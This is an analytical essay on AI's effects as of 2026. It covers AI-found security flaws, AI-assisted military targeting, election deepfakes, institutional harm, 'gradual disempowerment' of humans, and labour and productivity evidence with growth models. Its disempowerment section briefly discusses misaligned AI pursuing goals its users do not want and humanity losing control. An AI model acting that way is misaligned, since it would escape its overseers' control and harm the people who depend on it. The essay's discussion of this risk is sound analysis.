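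Repairs have not kept up with the software flaws that AI finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the combined total had a fix.

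This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI sped up the search for flaws while people still had to check and install the repairs. But the surge took about a year, and they generally expect effects to take decades. The surge also fits their later remark about thresholds in particular fields. Once models became good enough at finding flaws, the work of an entire profession changed, before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

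Armies may change faster than companies. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces relied on Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir that helps identify targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can review targets at once, so one cannot tell from this average how carefully anyone checked a particular strike.

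One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blame old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

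The strike certainly caused harm, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without AI, although a slower campaign might have left more time for someone to notice the mistake.

War is also where the argument from dependence is most plausible. A commander who insists on slower checks may lose to an enemy who doesn't, and the commercial incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are weaker when the people at risk are not customers. If armies come to plan around a thousand targets a day, warfare would change profoundly without AGI. One campaign is not enough evidence that this has happened.

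### The election deepfakes of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic false images, recordings or videos made with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted the opposite. They later checked the record in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, using every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections worldwide.

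In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Most of the campaign uses were attempts to improve ordinary material, and one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found that "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

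Kapoor and Narayanan think the forecasts failed because they focused on the supply of misinformation. AI makes false videos cheaper to produce, but it does not make people watch them, and most people who believe them already agreed with their message. The evidence is limited because WIRED's list may have missed many cases, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* reached much the same conclusion about the 2023 and 2024 elections, finding that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI.

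Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI. Campaigns had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Those sums include the cost of airing the advertisements, so they show how widely campaigns now use AI but don't measure how many votes it changed.

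Some researchers still see more caricature than deception. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) describes a North Carolina advertisement that showed Jessica Bichler, a candidate who owns a yoga studio, in poses no human body could hold. Although the advertisement carried an AI disclaimer, some of her supporters asked how her opponent had got into the studio to film her. Only 27 percent of the AI advertisements that Wesleyan counted had a disclaimer. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts also worry that voters will stop believing real footage.

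The forecasts of 2024 may therefore have been early in predicting how AI would be used, but the harm they predicted remains unproven. They also paid less attention to voters getting election information from AI. In a survey of voters that Xinhua describes, about two in five had received information about the election through an AI search summary, though only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. Advisers on both the left and the right now study how to influence the information AI models give voters about candidates.

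### Whether AI weakens institutions

None of these cases is a profound change by itself. Two groups of scholars argue that the damage is cumulative and that people miss it when they look at one harm at a time.

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI is "a death sentence" for universities, the free press and the rule of law. They use "institutions" to mean the shared rules and values of a field such as medicine or education, not organisations such as hospitals and schools. They think AI does this damage even when people use it as its designers intended.

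They give three reasons. When staff pass skilled work to AI, their own skills fade, and the organisation loses the knowledge that one employee hands to the next. When AI makes or shapes decisions, it removes chances for people to object and makes it unclear who is responsible. And when people turn to machines for what they used to get from each other, they lose the habit of working with those they disagree with. All of this can happen even if AI is not very capable, as long as it seems good enough for an organisation under financial pressure to use it in place of people.

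Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, answered that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to be, and real ones often fall well short. The abstract of his reply appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. His best example is people who cannot afford a lawyer, whose alternative to flawed advice from an AI is no advice at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell in April 2026, has more sympathy for the original argument. But he notes that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were declining long before AI, which he compares to fuel poured on a house that is already burning.

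Perlman's objection is strong because the essay describes how harm could happen but does not measure how much has happened. The Stanford review of AI in schools also supports the objection. It gives some support to the worry about lost skills, since students learned less when AI did their work, but it suggests that the result depends on how people use the technology.

Hartzog and Silbey mention a case that counts against their own argument, because it shows that institutions can sometimes refuse the terms on which a technology is offered. When companies such as Lexis offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that the schools train students on the companies' products, law schools and other institutions built their own free public databases.

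### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more far-reaching argument in *Position*. They fear a process they call "gradual disempowerment", which could happen without any AI system seizing power. They consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss.

People influence the economy, culture and government partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does their work, that reason weakens, even if every law and election stays in place. Losing influence in one area then worsens the losses in others. For example, people with less money have less influence over politics, and politicians who need them less have less reason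 to protect their incomes.

This process would be gradual, but it would not involve only limited AI, because people lose their importance to the economy only when machines can do most of what they do. That is close to other forecasters' threshold for advanced AI. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the disempowerment paper, suggest an earlier stage in which people compete with other people who use AI, before they compete with independent AI systems. If a team that lets AI make its value judgments works faster than one that doesn't, it may win the business, and more and more work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds.

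A critic replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who no longer earn wages could still own companies, and governments could tax whatever AI produces. Consumers would still choose what to watch and buy. Most people might lose influence, but it would pass to the owners of capital and the leaders of governments and AI companies, who would have strong reasons to keep it. The critic thinks AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, pursuing goals their users do not want, for everyone to lose control. The critic guesses that such a loss of control without misalignment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

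This objection is persuasive about who would lose power, but it offers most people little comfort. Someone with no shares and no wages would depend on the goodwill of those who had both. That would be a profound change by any ordinary standard, even if it did not disempower humanity as a whole.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario leaves out resistance. He finds that it includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, as though people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. Events in 2026 give him some support, as school districts banned AI and attorneys general intervened in a bankruptcy. He still thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict, possibly before such AI exists.

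*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow danger leaves time to respond, so most of the work can wait until the problem is easier to see. That is reasonable for harms that people can notice and undo. But the lawsuits over AI companions came after children had died, and the Maven inquiry came after the strike. Waiting is a bigger problem with disempowerment, because people who wait for clear evidence that they have lost influence may no longer have enough to regain it.

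## What AI has done to the economy so far

If AI were already making people less necessary to the economy, signs of it should be starting to appear in employment, pay and output per hour. The most detailed current figures come from the United States. They show that AI use is widespread but mostly light, that employers have hired fewer young people in some occupations, and that the current faster growth in productivity began before ChatGPT existed.

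### Who uses AI

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of them used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that the share was 25 percent by the start of December.

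Earlier figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The new question covers any business function, so part of the apparent jump since then comes from the change in wording.

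The survey also counts a three-person bakery and a supermarket chain equally. When the Bureau weights businesses by number of employees, the share for the first half of 2026 rises to 32 percent, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

Firms seem to predict their own AI adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that at the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use that June matched those plans. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reports that the latest figure for planned use is 28.2 percent. This points to steady growth rather than a sudden rush.

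Workers report more AI use than businesses do. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, up from 50 and 13 percent in February, according to a survey by the polling company Gallup (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think.

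In Gallup's February survey, only about one in ten employees at organisations adopting AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done, according to TechRadar's *New Gallup survey finds half of all US employees now use AI* (2026). Such surveys can't establish how much AI helps, because people who use it differ from people who don't. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) finds that users were already more likely to hold good jobs.

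Most companies cannot point to money they have made from AI. In the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. That figure relies on managers' own estimates and includes tiny effects. Profit is also a poor measure of AI's usefulness. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, competition may lower the price of contracts and leave the firms' profits unchanged.

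### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of AI and jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first appeared in August 2025. Its title compares young workers to the canaries that miners once used to detect poisonous gas. The August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. (Erik Brynjolfsson was also an organiser of "We Must Act Now".) The economists follow the same firms, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, month by month from January 2021. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divide them into five groups, and compare how employment has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

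They find no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

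Experienced workers show no comparable gap, though a simple collapse in demand for software should have hurt 45-year-old programmers too. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, since those in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI for help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, and young workers have mainly textbook knowledge.

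The biggest weakness in this evidence is that it may reflect education rather than AI. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points once the economists adjust for how many workers in each occupation went to college. If they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it shrinks to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be harming graduates because it does the kind of work they do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree gives the second explanation some support.

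Jobs more and less exposed to AI had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the analysis is set up. The economists describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

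Measures of how exposed jobs are to AI also disagree. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five of them and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people usually consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap with several measures, so this disagreement weakens their study less than it weakens claims about particular occupations.

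Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and stayed stable in less exposed industries. Changes in interest rates might account for up to a quarter of the decline. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, cites similar findings from Britain.

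The timing casts doubt on the theory that AI caused all of this. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Yet more than a year later, fewer than one business in twenty reported using AI to produce anything. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, and some workers may have used it without telling anyone, but neither seems likely to have caused such a fast drop. But the gap in ADP's data kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so AI is a more plausible cause of the recent widening than of the original fall.

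### Studies that find little effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on pay or hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. Unlike the exposure studies, this study observed who used AI. But its surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, and a study of employed people can easily miss those who were never hired.

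Researchers at the University of Maryland examined 155 million American job advertisements posted since 2018 and found no link between AI adoption and falling demand for workers. The university's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports that entry-level jobs made up 12.6 percent of advertisements in 2025, the highest share in eight years apart from the hiring surge after the pandemic. But not every advertisement leads to a hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. A rising entry-level share across the whole economy could also hide a fall in software or customer service.

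Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among AI-exposed workers after late 2022, but it estimated that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to find work in exposed occupations, according to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026). Both can be true because a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a shop does not count as unemployed.

People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which employers that use AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since growing companies have more money to spend on new technology, but it is better evidence that adopting AI doesn't usually lead to layoffs.

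Most of these studies can be right at once. Total employment has held up, people with jobs have mostly kept them, and young people have found it harder to enter some occupations. The studies mainly disagree about how much of that difficulty AI caused.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published a much larger estimate, 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. They compared actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, with the roughly 33.4 million jobs there would be if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

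The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million is an estimate that depends on how the earlier trend would have continued. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and the researchers acknowledge that both may have contributed. They also found that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. That average includes the hiring surge that the Maryland researchers set aside, which may be one reason the two groups reach such different conclusions.

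Employment in finance, information and professional services has fallen since late 2022 while their output kept growing, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). AI doing some of the work could explain this, but so could companies having hired too many people and then found that they could manage without them.

Direct counts of layoffs are smaller and vary widely from month to month. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 job cuts announced between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers attributed to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's abilities did not fall and rise with these counts, so the counts partly reflect how companies choose to explain their decisions. They also leave out people whom companies decided not to hire.

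Using a model that does not rely on company statements, Goldman estimated earlier in 2026 that AI reduces employment growth by about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaces people and adds about 9,000 where it helps them, a net reduction of 16,000. Around 5.3 million Americans leave or lose a job each month for all reasons, so an effect of that size matters to those affected but barely changes the national total. Workers displaced by AI may be worse off than the total suggests. In another Goldman study, people who lost jobs highly exposed to AI from 2025 onwards took about a month longer to find work than others who were laid off, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*. Survey respondents were not asked whether AI was the reason, so Goldman had to infer this from each worker's occupation and industry.

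### Output per hour

The latest official figures, for July to September 2026, look strong. Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, as output rose by 3.7 percent and hours worked by only 0.1 percent. Over the whole year it grew by 2.1 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that productivity often swings widely between quarters, so the yearly figure is more useful.

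Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. That difference matters a great deal if it lasts. After nearly seven years, an hour of work already produces almost 5 percent more than it would have at the old rate.

But AI can't explain all of the productivity growth, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT. Growth has also slowed since 2024, even as AI improved and spread. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and then by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

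Estimates of productivity growth also change as the data are revised. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimate of output. Mainly as a result, estimated annual productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. That revision is as large as many estimates of AI's entire effect so far.

Workers' share of output fell to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The drop fits Daron Acemoglu's argument that automation shifts income from workers to owners, but the share had been declining for years before generative AI.

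### Building data centres and using AI

GDP includes the cost of a new data centre in the year it is built, even if nobody ever uses it well. AI can therefore raise growth before it makes any work more efficient. By late 2026, American investment in AI hardware was running $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, according to Goldman's analysis, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. Spread evenly over four years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. The true contribution is smaller because the United States imports many of the chips and servers, and GDP subtracts imports.

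Construction also raises growth only while spending keeps increasing. Forecasters in June expected the largest cloud companies to increase their capital spending by 84 percent in 2026 and 22 percent in 2027. Goldman's analysts expected an increase of about 45 percent in 2027, to $1.1 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). These forecasts imply an increase of about $350 billion in 2026, followed in 2027 by about $340 billion on Goldman's forecast or $170 billion on the lower one. Even on Goldman's forecast, then, the spending would add no more to growth in 2027 than in 2026. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, expects the boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027.

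Goldman estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022 beyond the industry's usual trend, which has hidden some of the weakness in office employment. Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

Growth from using AI is harder to measure, because no official statistic isolates it. If half of all workers saved 3 percent of their time, as the Danish users did, and turned all of it into extra output, the economy would produce roughly 1.5 percent more. Over four years, that is a little under 0.4 percentage points a year. This estimate could be too low, because today's models probably save more time than those of 2024, or too high, because many of the people in Gallup's 53 percent hardly use them and some of the saved time produces no extra output. Total factor productivity would be a better guide than output per hour, since it removes the effect of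 extra equipment, but it would still not separate AI from everything else that makes firms more efficient.

### The productivity J-curve

Some economists think official figures miss gains that are already under way. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, sets out the main argument. Companies adopting a new general-purpose technology have to retrain staff, reorganise work and build new systems, and national accounts record little of this investment.

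Suppose a company with 100 employees makes 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Hours have not changed, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though those ten people have made something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent that year, but the company is only 15 percent better off than at the start. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would raise the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent.

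The theory is sensible, but it can be used to explain away any disappointing number. One way to test it is to calculate how much unrecorded investment it requires. To hide one percentage point of growth in a year, that investment must rise by about 1 percent of GDP, or some $330 billion. To hide a point every year for three years, it must end up about $1 trillion a year higher than it began. Companies may be reorganising on that scale, but it seems doubtful, since only a tenth of employees at organisations that have adopted AI strongly agree that it has transformed their work.

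Later data could refute the J-curve theory as applied to AI. Once spending on reorganisation levels off, measured productivity growth should rise well above its old rate. If companies have finished most of that work by the early 2030s and productivity is still growing by 1.5 percent a year, there was no large hidden gain. Firms that reorganised early should also pull ahead of similar firms that started late. If they have not pulled ahead after about five years, the investment was probably wasted. So far the United States has not had the dip that the theory predicts, at least in the national figures, so the J-curve is not needed to explain why productivity is low.

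### The fall in AI shares

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187.

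None of those worries is about whether AI works. A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company's owners to receive and how much investors value money later compared with money now. Long-term interest rates have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026. A rise from 4 to 5 percent reduces the present value of a profit due in ten years by 9 percent, even if the profit is just as certain. Most of the rise since early 2026 probably came before the October record, so it does not explain the timing. Profits can also fall short of expectations because competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers.

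The Nasdaq lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but the internet still went on to change shopping, news and office work. Investors had been wrong about which companies would profit and how soon. They could misjudge AI in the same way, so the earlier boom in AI shares was poor evidence that AI would transform the economy.

A market fall can still affect the next few years. Goldman estimated that gains in AI shares had added about 0.4 percentage points to American consumer spending growth over the previous year, because people who feel richer spend more. Falling share prices could reverse that. The large cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). If lenders lose confidence, companies will build fewer data centres, and AI may improve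 and spread more slowly.

The fall in share prices also affects estimates of the J-curve. Economists can't observe a company's hidden investments directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred their value from share prices. The same method would have given a higher estimate of hidden productivity in September 2026 than in December, although the companies had barely changed.

### How large an effect the figures could detect

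Suppose that productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI added half a point a year, economists would need about sixteen years of data to distinguish its effect from chance with reasonable confidence. If it added five points, one year would be enough. The productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not already multiplied economic growth, but they don't reliably distinguish a modest effect from none.

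Some of AI's effects would not appear in economic statistics at all. A free chatbot that explains a medical bill adds almost nothing to GDP, even if it is very helpful. New kinds of work are also hard to count, since official surveys sort people into existing occupations. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* finds that these surveys can be poor at capturing the jobs that emerging technologies create. Estimates of AI's effect on employment may therefore count lost jobs, such as copywriting, more reliably than the jobs that replace them.

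A change can show up in detailed payroll records much sooner than in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so a 19 percent gap in AI-exposed jobs hardly affects total employment. If AI is the cause and its effect spreads, a similar gap should appear next among workers in their late twenties and thirties. As of June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found only a small and uncertain gap among those aged 26 to 30, and no clear gap among older workers.

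## Whether automation will speed up economic growth

The productivity figures rule out an enormous effect of AI so far, but they don't show how large the effect might become. Forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" suggests 30 percent or more, according to Moll and Imas's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Daron Acemoglu expects roughly 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, which Harford thinks people might not notice (*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, 2025).

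Many of these forecasters expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they disagree about how much of the economy's work it will take over and how much the remaining work will limit growth.

### Growth arithmetic

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. If output multiplies by M over T years, the annual growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that expands tenfold grows by 16.6 percent.

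| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

These rates are averages, and growth is unlikely to jump immediately. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent.

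In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often had double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. But those countries could adopt technology that others had already invented. In the United States, average income has grown by about 2 percent a year over 150 years that included the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

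### How automation could make growth accelerate

Economists often describe production with a simple formula:

output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, A is technology, and *a* is again capital's share of income, about a third. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. A second computer helps an office worker less than the first, which economists call diminishing returns. A country therefore can't grow forever just by building more machines, because eventually all its investment goes into replacing the ones that wear out.

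Automation raises *a*, because extra machines can do work that used to require extra people. With *a* at two-thirds, doubling the capital raises output by 59 percent. If machines do everything, *a* is 1, and doubling the capital doubles the output. The economy can then reinvest its output without running short of workers. Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will explode, show that a standard undergraduate model with this feature and ordinary-looking numbers can produce explosive growth.

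Removing diminishing returns does not guarantee fast growth, however. In a fully automated economy, growth is

(share of output invested ÷ years of output that the capital stock is worth) − share of capital that wears out each year

If people invest 25 percent of output each year, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the economy grows 2.1 percent a year, no faster than today. If AI made capital so productive that the amount needed was worth only one year of output, growth would be 20 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that are much more productive for their cost, or people who invest a much larger share of what they earn.

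Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three reasons why AI that can do most human work might raise growth about tenfold. Companies can build AI workers much faster than societies can raise and educate people. Automating many tasks within a few years also produces a burst of growth, even if only once. And a growing AI workforce could bring back increasing returns to scale. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output with existing technology, but doubling the number of researchers too improves the technology, so output more than doubles. In modern economies, extra income has not reliably led to extra people, but it could pay for extra AI researchers. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find none of them decisive.

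Research adds a second way for growth to accelerate, but new ideas get harder to find. A common way to write this is

growth rate of ideas = c × R ÷ A^2.86

where R is the amount of research, A is the stock of ideas and c is a constant. The exponent comes from American data. A permanent doubling of research doubles the growth rate of ideas at first. As ideas accumulate, the rate falls back, and in the long run the stock is only about 27 percent larger than it would have been.

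For growth to keep accelerating, new ideas have to increase the effective amount of research, for example by improving the AI that does it. Under this formula, each 1 percent improvement in ideas must raise that amount by more than 2.86 percent. If the increase is smaller, each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that stays slow or costly and so limits the gain from automating other tasks. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and every unit requires all the firm's tasks in fixed proportions. AI then takes over the tasks that 20 of them did, at no cost. Those 20 people move to the remaining tasks, which 80 people used to do, so output rises to 100/80, or 1.25 times its old level. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the labour, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level.

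| Share of labour that becomes free | Maximum output | Added growth per year, if spread over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% |
| 99% | 100 times | 36% |

Automating labour raises output modestly until most labour is automated, and then enormously. Automating the first half of all labour doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. To produce 10 percent growth for 15 years through automation alone, AI would have to take over about 76 percent of all labour. People using the same arithmetic can therefore reach completely different forecasts, depending on whether they expect AI to do half of all work or nearly all of it.

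Charles Jones of Stanford calls bottleneck tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. In a May 2026 talk to Stanford alumni, he said that infinite software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer, since software is about 2 percent of GDP.

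The fixed-proportions example assumes too generously that every displaced accountant can do the work that remains. Conversable Economist describes a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, amounting to half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent, compared with 100 percent in the table. The 19 percent figure follows if, for example, nobody changes jobs and having more of one task makes up only slightly for having less of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, where zero means fixed proportions). How easily people can move to the remaining work matters almost as much as what AI can do.

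In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use historical data to try to measure weak links. They find that switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least five percentage points a year faster than people. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, almost all the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

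In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the future, growth accelerates for the next 75 years and eventually reaches at least 5 percent a year. But output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060. They call these results very preliminary, mainly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of each industry that firms had automated.

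Predicting AI's effects from decades without it is also risky. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI may change how scientists find ideas, by making it easier to combine earlier work and choose promising directions. Jones has also simulated a break with the past, in which all machines improve as fast as computer chips have and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

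### Acemoglu's estimate and a higher one

Acemoglu's low forecast comes from a short formula:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks that firms automate × average cost saving on those tasks

According to Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth*, about a fifth of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could soon profitably automate about a quarter of those, or 5 percent of all tasks. If AI reduces the cost of each by about 15 percent, total factor productivity rises by 0.75 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

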